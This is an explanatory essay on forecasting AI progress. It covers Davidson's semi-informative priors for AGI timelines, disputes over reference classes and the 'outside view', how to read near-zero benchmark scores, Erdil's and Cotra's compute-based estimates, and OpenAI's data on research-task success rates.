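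Even the number of jumps depends on how the researchers projected past trends. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of the usual projections. But warships had been growing along an accelerating curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it.

Some jumps were also predictable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did, in 1919, it travelled about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Someone could have predicted this jump by following the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by following crossing times alone.

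A jump may also be a sign of faster progress afterwards. Progress changed pace sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump shouldn't assume that progress will return to its old pace.

### From Laplace's rule to a chance of AGI

Knowing how often jumps happen isn't enough to forecast when AGI will arrive. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to estimate this without looking at what AI could do. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually given for the founding of AI research, and each year learned only how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He then asked what that person should believe about when AGI would arrive. By AGI he meant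 programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset. These assumptions give a probability of (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

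Every year so far has passed without AGI and counts as a failure. After n failures, the only success is the imaginary one, so the chance of success next year is 1 ÷ (n + 2). There were 64 failed years between 1956 and 2020, which makes the chance 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20 per cent by the end of 2036.

Davidson considers this far too high. The same rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance in the first ten, although people knew even in 1956 that ambitious research rarely succeeds so fast. The result also depends on an arbitrary unit of time. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance for the first ten years becomes 99 per cent. People make a similar mistake when they assume that something will last about as long in the future as it has so far. A building that has stood for a month will probably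 stand much longer than another month, because most buildings do.

His remedy is to add more imaginary failures. If p is the probability of success in the first year, the forecaster imagines one success and 1/p − 1 failures. (In technical terms, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1/p − 1 replaces Laplace's uniform one.) After n real failures:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

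With Davidson's preferred p of 1/300, the chance after 64 failures is 1 in 364. To get the chance of AGI by 2036, we multiply the chances of failure in each of the next 16 years:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 363/379 = 16/379, or about 4 per cent.

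The 64 failures only lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson compares this with arriving in an unfamiliar country and seeing no rain for ten days. If you had thought rain as likely as not on any given day, your estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/12. If you had expected rain one day in fifty, it only falls from 1/50 to 1/60, because you already expected ten dry days. Similarly, someone who always thought AGI would be hard learns little from decades without it. Even when Davidson gave each failure twice as much weight, the chance of AGI by 2036 only fell to 3.6 per cent.

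A forecaster who uses the formula to get 1 per cent by 2036 must start with a p of about 1/1,500, which implies that in 1956 there was an even chance of AGI taking more than 1,500 years. That is a strong opinion about research, and the fact that people have been trying for decades doesn't support it. No value of p gives more than 20 per cent in this version, so someone who put the chance at 50 per cent in 2020 must have been relying on other evidence, probably about what AI systems could already do.

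### Where the first-year probability comes from

Davidson chose p using reference classes. If a share q of the cases in a class succeeded within T years, the matching p is given by 1/p = 1 + T × (1 − q) ÷ q. For instance, if a quarter of hard problems in computer science were solved within 20 years (his hypothetical figure), 1/p would be 1 + 20 × 3 = 61. His preferred value of 1/300 corresponds to a 25 per cent chance of success within a century.

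He used four classes. In the table, the last column applies the formula for 16 years after 64 failures.

| Reference class | First-year probability p | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of serious research fields | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | below 9%, perhaps below 4% |
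| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson thinks the first class is the most relevant, and it also gives him a lower bound of 1/3000. He listed 11 great achievements of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. But a list of achievements leaves out the goals that researchers never reached. If there were also 11 failures, half of all the projects would have succeeded only once the slowest success was complete, much later than 75 years. Davidson's cautious estimate allows for this bias, although he had no count of failures to measure it.

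The second class checks the first. Davidson supposes that research fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. If all ten had AI's record of 64 failed years, the formula would give about 0.6 arrivals with p at 1/100 and about 0.3 with p at 1/300. A much higher p would give far more arrivals than anyone expects.

Davidson uses the third class to quantify a common objection, that AGI is unlikely to be near because its effects would be so enormous. He assumes that two developments in history have had effects on that scale, and assigns more of the probability to years with faster technological progress. AGI would be only one such development, so the resulting probability is an upper bound for AGI. The bound is shaky because perhaps no past development was as important as AGI would be.

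The conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. But Davidson considers this the least informative class because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and accepts that a reasonable person could choose a p at least three times higher or lower.

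### Start dates, researchers and computing power

The forecaster must also choose when to start counting failures. The usual date is 1956, but Davidson also considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for each start date.

| First-year probability | From 2000 | From 1956 | From 1650 |
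|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The start date matters most when p is high, because failures are then more surprising. One could even start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. This gives about 0.2 per cent for every p in the table, but only because it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year with computers. When Davidson gave early years less weight, for example in proportion to population or economic growth, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years. With p at 1/300, the result was about 3 per cent.

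A calendar year may be the wrong unit for a trial, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1 per cent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2014, which he treats as normal for a research field. For AI he uses 11 per cent, based on the growth in published papers. AI's total therefore grows as much in one year as a normal field's does in about 2.5 years. The 64 failed years count as about 159 and the next 16 as about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8 per cent.

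In a third version, a trial is each 1 per cent increase in the most computing power ever used to develop one AI system. Davidson starts from the computing power one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020, prices had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion, and developing the language model GPT-3 had used an estimated $4.6 million of computing. He treats five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research effort. The resulting probability is 7 per cent if the largest project of 2036 spends $100 million, and 13 per cent if it spends $100 billion. He then averages these results with others that rely on speculative comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Some of those start counting much later and so include fewer failures, which raises the average to 15 per cent.

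| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson initially gave each of these versions a weight of 30 per cent and gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then reduced the weight of versions that had made AGI likely by 2020, because it had not been built by then. Similarly, if a button makes a sound on either 80 per cent or 1 per cent of presses, hearing nothing on the first press makes the 1 per cent rate more likely. His final estimate of the probability of AGI is 8 per cent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and 20 per cent by 2100.

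The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, four times Davidson's estimate. The definitions of AGI differ, but much of the gap presumably comes from what the experts had seen AI do, which Davidson deliberately left out of his estimate.

### Objections to the calculation

The most obvious objection is that the result depends mostly on the inputs. Davidson agrees, and says that other people using his framework would get different answers. He believes that using a different formula with the same inputs would change the result by less than a factor of two.

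Others object to the idea of a trial. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the method by the research group Epoch AI, denied that AGI research has a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability, and called the assumption useless. Davidson answers that the size of a trial makes no difference if the forecaster chooses p to suit it. For example, a forecaster who starts from a 10 per cent chance in the first 20 years can divide those years into months without changing the forecast. This resolves the choice between years and months, but not the choice between years, researchers and computing power, which moves the central estimate from 4 to 15 per cent.

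It's also unrealistic to assume that every year has the same chance, since AGI was surely more likely in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. This moved probability from the early years to later ones. With p at 1/300, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred.

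Adding requirements raises the probability here, even though it should make success harder, because this version doesn't specify how many of the achievements are already complete. For all the forecaster knows, only one remains. If we knew that three were still missing, and each had the 20 per cent chance that Laplace's rule gives, the chance of getting all three by 2036 would be 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. A forecaster can therefore get a very low number by listing what AI still lacks, but this calculation assumes that the gaps are independent, and one breakthrough might close all three.

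A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should work for other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson considers even stranger cases, such as discovering the philosopher's stone. He would give these a lower p, an earlier start date and a higher chance of being impossible, and would note that hardly anyone is working on them. These adjustments are sensible, but they are also judgements about what is plausible, so the method can't settle an argument with someone who finds AGI as implausible as alchemy.

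The largest omission, as Davidson himself points out, is evidence about how close AI has come to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since AI was clearly years away from doing everything people can do. He calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, the 8 per cent would fall to 4.6 per cent. In the version with calendar years, the probability would fall from 16/379 (4.2 per cent) to 11/379 (2.9 per cent). Nearly all of that drop comes from having five fewer years left, as the yearly chance only falls from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369. Someone who used the formula today would get a lower number for 2036 than in 2020, however much AI had improved since. The formula gives a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but it leaves out most of what we know about AI.

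### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

Davidson called his method an outside view, a term that Kokotajlo wants people to give up. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo lists practices he has heard people call outside views, and makes a second list for inside views. A model of AI timelines by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra appears on both lists. So does extrapolating a trend, which people call an inside view if they also argue that it's the right trend to extrapolate. Kokotajlo recommends naming the actual practice, such as "reference class forecasting", "analogy", "deference" or "intuition". He doesn't object to reference classes, and gives Davidson's four as an example of using the term properly, with data, though Davidson says he had good data for only one of them.

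In a later edit, Kokotajlo credits Yudkowsky with the distinction between a reference class and an analogy. A reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance, while an analogy can rest on one or two loosely similar cases. By that standard, most comparisons between AI and earlier technologies are analogies. Yudkowsky has also long complained that people choose whichever class gives the answer they already believe, then call it the outside view as though there were only one. Davidson's table would make this easy. A sceptic could cite the lower bound for research goals and get 0.5 per cent, an enthusiast could cite the optimistic estimate and get 12 per cent, and both could claim to be following history. But the complaint applies equally to the class that Manheim attributes to Yudkowsky, the accelerating evolution of intelligence.

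Some reviewers of Kokotajlo's essay defended the term "outside view". One replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", which is no reason to stop using them, and said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved his own judgements. He suggested that people pause and say more precisely what they mean. Kokotajlo called that proposal very sensible but still preferred his own. Another reviewer thought the two lists differed meaningfully, because the outside methods involve looking for patterns and the inside ones involve looking for mechanisms.

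The best argument for base rates is that they keep forecasters from relying too much on vivid stories. Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing even though it can only make it less likely, as with Kahneman and Tversky's planners, who imagined each stage of a project going well. Detailed accounts of how a laboratory will build AGI by a certain year have this problem, as do detailed accounts of why every attempt will fail. A forecaster who first writes down 4 or 8 per cent has to say which evidence justifies moving away from that number and by how much, but this helps only if the number comes from an actual count of past cases.

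Manheim suggests consulting several reference classes. A commenter on his essay asked how to weight them, since the number of possible classes is practically unlimited and people mostly consider those that come to mind. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing, but that it matters more to understand what causes the outcome. For example, the exact choice of comparable shares matters much less with a good model of how share prices move. Understanding the causes is harder with AGI, because researchers disagree about whether time, people or computing power drives progress. But they can at least say which one they think drives it, and the table of trials then shows how much that belief changes the forecast.

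### Rules for choosing and combining classes

A forecaster can't make the choice of class objective, but can make it harder to choose a class for its answer.

1. **Name the classes before calculating anything.** Write down which cases belong to each class, when the count starts and what counts as a trial. If you add a class after seeing the results, say so.
2. **Include the failures.** Look for lists that people made before the outcomes were known. Davidson suggests collecting technologies that people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century, then checking how many arrived and how well his method would have predicted them. He had not done this when he published.
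3. **Use several classes that differ in substance.** Ambitious research goals and mathematical conjectures are different kinds of evidence. Two lists of famous inventions probably share most of their entries and should count as little more than one.
4. **Give a causal reason for each weight.** "Computing power gets 40 per cent because I think larger training runs cause most of the progress" is a claim that others can dispute with evidence. "It feels about right" isn't.
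5. **Report the spread.** Publish the result for each class next to the combined figure, so that readers who reject one class can see what remains. Davidson gave 1 and 18 per cent alongside his 8, and provided an online tool in which readers can enter their own assumptions.

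## Forecasting tasks that current systems cannot do

Forecasters need past cases to estimate a base rate and past measurements to estimate a trend. For a task that no system can do yet, they may have only a series of scores at or near zero. These scores are weak evidence about when a system will succeed, and they don't by themselves show that success is far off.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

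Suppose a task has ten steps, and a system fails the whole task if it gets any step wrong. If every step is equally hard, the scores look like this:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, a system that improves from 50 to 70 per cent on each step raises its score on the whole task from about 0.1 to 3 per cent. Improving to 90 per cent on each step raises the score to about 35 per cent. Someone who sees only a final score near zero can't tell whether the system succeeds at 50 or 70 per cent on each step. Small tests make this harder, because a system able to solve 6 per cent of a certain kind of problem would still solve none out of 48 about one time in twenty.

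FrontierMath Tier 4 is a mathematics benchmark of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 for the new version in June. Two of the remaining 43 are public and don't count, so 97.6 per cent is 40 out of 41. If the seven removed problems had stayed and Astra had failed them all, it would still have scored 40 out of 48, or 83 per cent. The errors also lowered the early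 scores, but only slightly. Five per cent of 48 is two or three problems, which is at most about 10 per cent of the problems that needed no correction.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Five of the eight problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs in 2025 were among the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. Astra failed only one problem in the set, so it must have solved nearly all of the withheld ones. OpenAI's access would be a serious concern if its models did well only on the other 28.

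GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13 per cent) in a single run about three months after the benchmark's release. A forecaster who converted the scores of 5 and 13 per cent into odds, and assumed the odds would keep multiplying at the same rate, would have predicted about 85 per cent for September 2026, close to the actual score. But one fewer solved problem would have lowered that forecast to 68 per cent, and one more would have raised it to 93 per cent. At launch there was only one score, so forecasters had no rate to extrapolate.

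Designers usually aim a new test at what current systems can't do, so a first score near zero is partly a result of the design. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, in March 2025. The best models initially solved a few per cent of it, although an OpenAI model had solved about three-quarters of the older ARC-AGI-1 three months earlier. By December 2025 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was above 50 per cent, and in 2026 the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1 per cent. A chart that treated the three versions as one test would wrongly show AI losing nearly all of its ability each time a new version was released.

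These tests are famous partly because scores rose so fast. Scores on other tests have stayed low for much longer. Go programs, for example, took decades to beat a professional. Karnofsky notes in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that computers played superhuman chess in 1997, long before they could reliably tell photos of dogs from photos of cats. Telling them apart was still the subject of a public contest in 2013. A low score is therefore compatible with success next year or in thirty years, so a forecaster needs other evidence.

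### Extrapolation and intrinsic difficulty

Ege Erdil's Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) makes the best-known argument about what evidence forecasters should use. Erdil distinguishes two methods. A forecaster can extrapolate from what AI does now and how fast it has improved, or estimate how hard a task is in itself from the computing power the human brain uses for it, the available training data and the cost of telling a system whether it has succeeded.

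He thinks extrapolation is often better for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, while reasoning from a task's difficulty is much better for tasks it can't do at all or does very badly. He also expects most of AI's future economic value to come from the second group. If so, people who only extrapolate will greatly underestimate AI's effects, however carefully they measure its present performance. He says that even people who try to allow for new abilities tend to imagine the present kind of AI spreading gradually to neighbouring tasks.

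The odds calculation for FrontierMath fits the first half of Erdil's argument, since extrapolation became possible once models could solve a few problems. He relies on history for the second half.

### Four forecasts that started from the AI of their day

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how susceptible jobs were to computerisation. In the passage Erdil quotes, they assume that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. On that assumption, computers would do best at well-specified problems with measurable and easily checked criteria for success. Over the next decade, deep learning removed the need for such rules. A language model learns from examples, and nobody has to understand its internal calculations.

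Frey and Osborne were wrong about how computers would do the work, and so about which work was out of reach, but their point about checkable success is still useful. Developers can train a model by trial and error most easily where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Erdil concedes that clear specifications matter for this reason, which differs from the one Frey and Osborne gave.

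His second case is the idea of "prediction machines", from a book of that name, which described AI as an advance in statistics that would make predictions cheap. From 2012 to 2019 most progress came from supervised learning, in which people label examples and a system learns to predict the label, such as whether a photograph contains a face. One could defend the term "prediction machines" even for language models, because they are trained to predict the next piece of text. But the book's readers could not easily have inferred that sufficiently good prediction of text would produce essays and computer programs.

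The third case is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016, showing what AI could do at the time. Erdil points out that it doesn't mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were AI's most prominent abilities nine years later. Ng was describing the present, so these omissions weren't mistakes, but anyone who had used the table to predict where AI would improve would have missed all of these areas.

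Robin Hanson's 2012 method was more explicit. He asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the past 20 years, then extrapolated, which put human-level AI a century or more away. If an expert says 10 per cent, for example, the remaining 90 per cent takes another 180 years at the same speed, but less than 50 if each 20-year period covers twice as much ground as the one before. The expert's answer doesn't show which rate to assume. Unlike the other cases, Hanson's forecast is for a date still far off, so Erdil can call it implausible but can't yet count it as a failure.

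Karnofsky raises a more basic problem with Hanson's question, which is that there is no agreed way to measure the distance. He would like to graph how impressive AI is and extend the line until it reaches transformative AI, but he knows of no vertical axis that experts would accept. One researcher tells him a new result is huge, while another calls it minor. AI could progress through school exams year by year, as a child does. It could also match insects, then mice, then monkeys, in which case it might not pass an exam for ten-year-olds until just before it could do science. Or it might first do tasks that take a person one second, then tasks that take ten seconds. METR later based its time horizon on something like this last scale, which gave forecasters an axis for software tasks but not for everything else.

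Erdil's list is one-sided because all four cases are forecasts that he considers too cautious, and he doesn't compare them with forecasts from first principles that were too bold. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that the brain performs about 10¹³ calculations a second, and expected a supercomputer to match human intelligence by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s without matching human intelligence. Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 1999, with 10¹⁶ operations a second, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. His forecast looks much better now than it did for most of the years since, but it hasn't come true yet. The historical record therefore shows that extrapolators miss new abilities, but not that forecasts from first principles get the dates right.

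### What Acemoglu's estimate assumes

Erdil believes that economists are still making the old mistake, and his main example is an estimate by Daron Acemoglu of how much AI will raise productivity over ten years. Erdil reconstructs it from four numbers:

1. Language models could take over or assist with about 20 per cent of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages.
2. Automation would be worth its cost for 23 per cent of those tasks, a share that comes from research on computer vision.
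3. Where firms do use AI, it saves about 30 per cent of labour costs.
4. Labour makes up about half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 15 per cent.

Multiplying the first two figures gives the share of the economy that AI affects, 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 per cent. If a task costs 15 per cent less, the same money buys 17.6 per cent more of it (1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.176). The overall gain over ten years is then 4.6 per cent of 17.6 per cent, or about 0.8 per cent. The abstract of Acemoglu's draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives an upper limit slightly below this, 0.71 per cent.

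That figure is for total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Erdil calls it an increase in economic output, but according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu expects output to grow by more, 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade.

The 20 per cent figure is the one based on present capabilities, because it counts only tasks that researchers in 2023 thought language models could help with. Erdil considers the result reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models. He objects to applying it to AI ten years later, which he expects to do many things that language models couldn't do at all.

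Counting more tasks would raise the estimate only so far. If AI could help with every task in the economy and the other numbers stayed the same, the gain would be 0.23 × 17.6 per cent, or about 4 per cent. If AI were also worth its cost for every task, the gain would be 17.6 per cent. That would be a very large gain for one technology in ten years, but far short of another industrial revolution. For anything larger, AI would have to save much more than 30 per cent of the labour on each task, or do something other than make existing tasks cheaper. The estimates of labour savings and of how often AI is worth its cost are also based on the AI of the early 2020s, and the result depends on them at least as much as on the list of tasks.

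According to *AI Economics* (2026), Acemoglu and Anthropic used the same formula with nearly identical figures for the range of tasks and labour's share of income. Their results differ only because they assumed different productivity gains per task; Acemoglu took his from controlled experiments. Forecasters can therefore agree about what AI can do today and still disagree widely about its effects, even before considering new abilities.

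Acemoglu does consider tasks beyond AI's present reach, and he judges them by how hard they are in themselves, as Erdil recommends. In the abstract of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he argues that even his modest figure may be too high, because the early evidence comes from easy-to-learn tasks. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is no objective measure of success from which a system could learn. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to about 0.05 per cent a year, by MIT's account. He also states that his formula assumes AI's effects come from cheaper or more productive work on particular tasks. A critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *contra acemoglu on ai*, objects that this assumption excludes the most important channels from the outset.

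Erdil and Acemoglu disagree about which tasks are hard. The research behind Acemoglu's 20 per cent treated scientific skill as protecting a job from language models. Erdil expects the reverse because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard for machines, and vice versa. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make animals efficient at seeing and moving, but very little time to make people efficient at science. He therefore expects AI to catch up sooner in science, particularly where it has plenty of data. FrontierMath scores since then fit his prediction, but it wasn't a very risky one for mathematics, where the first reasoning models had already improved sharply, as a graph in his essay shows. Mathematics also has the objective measures of success that Acemoglu says are missing elsewhere.

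### The human brain as a reference level

Karnofsky compares forecasting to watching a pan of water that has gone from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit and will boil at 212, though it isn't bubbling yet. Similarly, in January 2020 one could have predicted full hospitals from the growth in COVID-19 cases while the hospitals were still quiet. In both examples, the forecaster tracks an underlying quantity that changes steadily and knows roughly what level it must reach. For AI, that quantity could be computing power, but it is hard to determine how much is needed. Erdil, like Moravec and Kurzweil, bases his estimate on the brain.

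Researchers count computing in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one basic calculation such as an addition. Since the brain can do every mental task that people do, Erdil reasons that a developer with the following resources could build a system that does them too:

- about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second to run the system, which is his estimate for the brain
- about 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, because a person lives for roughly 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30
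- as much training data as a person takes in while growing up
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's

Developers already have the first three for most tasks. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP about two years before he wrote. AI still couldn't do everything people do, so he concludes that the algorithms were worse.

He then asks how much computing it might take to find a good enough one. Evolution found the brain's, and he argues from physical limits on the useful computation possible during evolution that this search took much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP. He estimates that AI developers had used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP in total so far. The answer presumably lies between these figures, and with no good way to narrow it down, he gives each tenfold increase in that range the same probability.

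Erdil expects the cumulative total to grow about a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. A starting point of 10³⁰ is 15 orders below the upper limit, so the chance of finding the algorithm during that growth is 3 ÷ 15, or 20 per cent. Starting from 10²⁶, which is 19 orders below the limit, lowers the chance to 16 per cent. He halves the 20 per cent figure because the whole model might be wrong, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the system, and can spread the cost of training over millions of copies.

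It's easy to test how much the result depends on each assumption. The table gives the probability before halving.

| Assumption changed | Starting from 10³⁰ | Starting from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 16% |
| Computing grows a hundredfold | 13% | 11% |
| Computing grows ten-thousandfold | 27% | 21% |
| Upper limit is 10⁴⁰ | 30% | 21% |
| Probability rises steadily from zero towards the upper limit | 4% | 2% |
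| Probability falls steadily to zero at the upper limit | 36% | 29% |

Erdil knows the starting point only to within a factor of 10,000, but this uncertainty makes little difference. The shape of the distribution matters most, and there is no evidence about it. Most of the probability belongs near the top if you think that finding such an algorithm would take something close to a rerun of evolution, and near the bottom if you think that researchers search far more cleverly than natural selection. Spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude is a compromise between these views, but it is also a choice of scale. Spreading it evenly over the number of calculations would give the next thousandfold increase a chance of about one in a trillion, since 10³³ is a tiny fraction of 10⁴⁵.

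The calculation also treats failure differently from Davidson's formula, in which each year without AGI makes success in the next year slightly less likely. Erdil's model assumes that success is certain by 10⁴⁵ FLOP, so each failure makes success at the next step more likely. If the next thousandfold increase in computing doesn't produce AGI, the one after it has a chance of 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent. A forecaster who accepts the model will therefore become more confident that AGI is coming soon the longer it fails to arrive, as long as computing keeps growing at the same pace. That is reasonable only if the upper limit applies to human researchers, who might run out of ideas, money or electricity well before reaching it.

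Erdil's method, which he presents as an alternative to anchoring on the present, also has a present reference level, the amount of computing developers have used so far. It is still an improvement because it replaces a test score stuck at zero with a quantity that grows steadily.

### An earlier attempt with biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra had made the most thorough calculation of this kind in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky called it the forecast he found most informative. Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. She weighted several "biological anchors", ranging from the computing a brain does during childhood to all the computing done by evolution. She then projected when somebody would be able and willing to pay for that much computing, as chips became cheaper, methods improved and budgets grew. Her median date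 for such a system was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

Cotra's main unknown was the size of the final training run, whereas Erdil's is the length of the search for the right algorithm. If Cotra's lowest anchor had been correct, training runs beyond about 10²⁴ FLOP should have produced a system equal to an adult. Instead, they produced chatbots that were very good at some tasks and very bad at others. This rules out the most optimistic biological forecasts and is why Erdil had to explain what was still missing. Cotra nevertheless moved her forecast ten years earlier. Most of the range between her childhood and evolution anchors remains open, and nobody has found a way to narrow it without looking at what AI systems can do.

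### What the brain can't tell a forecaster

An existence proof is not enough to predict when a technology will arrive. People had known for thousands of years from watching birds that something heavier than air can fly, but this did not help them predict that the first aeroplane would fly in 1903. Likewise, the brain makes it hard to argue that human-level AI is impossible, but a forecaster needs further assumptions to predict the year it will arrive. In Erdil's case, these are the even spread and the thousandfold growth.

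Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by a factor of up to 1,000, from Moravec's 10¹³ to Erdil's 10¹⁵ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. If computing becomes twice as cheap every two years, a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by about 20 years. This made the older forecasts less reliable, because their dates depended directly on when computers would match the brain. It matters less for Erdil's. Even if the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, 30 years of experience come to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is no more than his lowest estimate of what developers had already used in total. Running such a system would cost a hundred times as much as running one at 10¹⁵, but the obstacle would still be the algorithm.

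### When benchmarks fall and practical work lags

The fast rise of benchmark scores can also mislead in the other direction. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post by the futurist Ramez Naam on the blog Noahpinion, compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI had just released on how its own researchers used its models. OpenAI had grouped the researchers' tasks by how long a person would need, and recorded how often the models succeeded with and without human help. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. Naam estimates that they reached 80 per cent success at a task length of about 15 minutes, and that their performance in July was no better than the average since January. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80 per cent success at a task length of three hours, twelve times as long.

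Naam admits that his comparison is imperfect. OpenAI's researchers use different models from those METR tested and give them different tasks. METR also found that AI did substantially worse when people judged its work as a whole than when the work was scored automatically. So some gap was to be expected, though perhaps not one this large.

His impression that nothing improved is less well supported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the source of the data, reports that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, although people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A November update, summarised in the news site Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), gave clearer figures. Between March and October,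 estimated success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

Naam used the same update for *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and still found an 80 per cent horizon of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or unsolvable requests, and nine minutes at Google. Both readings can be correct, since a model may keep failing a fifth of its short tasks because of vague instructions or broken tools while it gets much better at long ones. A forecaster who follows the 80 per cent horizon will see almost no progress, while one who follows four-hour tasks will see the success rate nearly double or triple in seven months. The 80 per cent horizon is the better guide to when researchers can stop checking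 the work, and success on four-hour tasks is the better guide to how much of the work AI can attempt.

The results also depended heavily on the kind of work. According to Infobae, the models completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models, so an average of the two would be a poor forecast for either.

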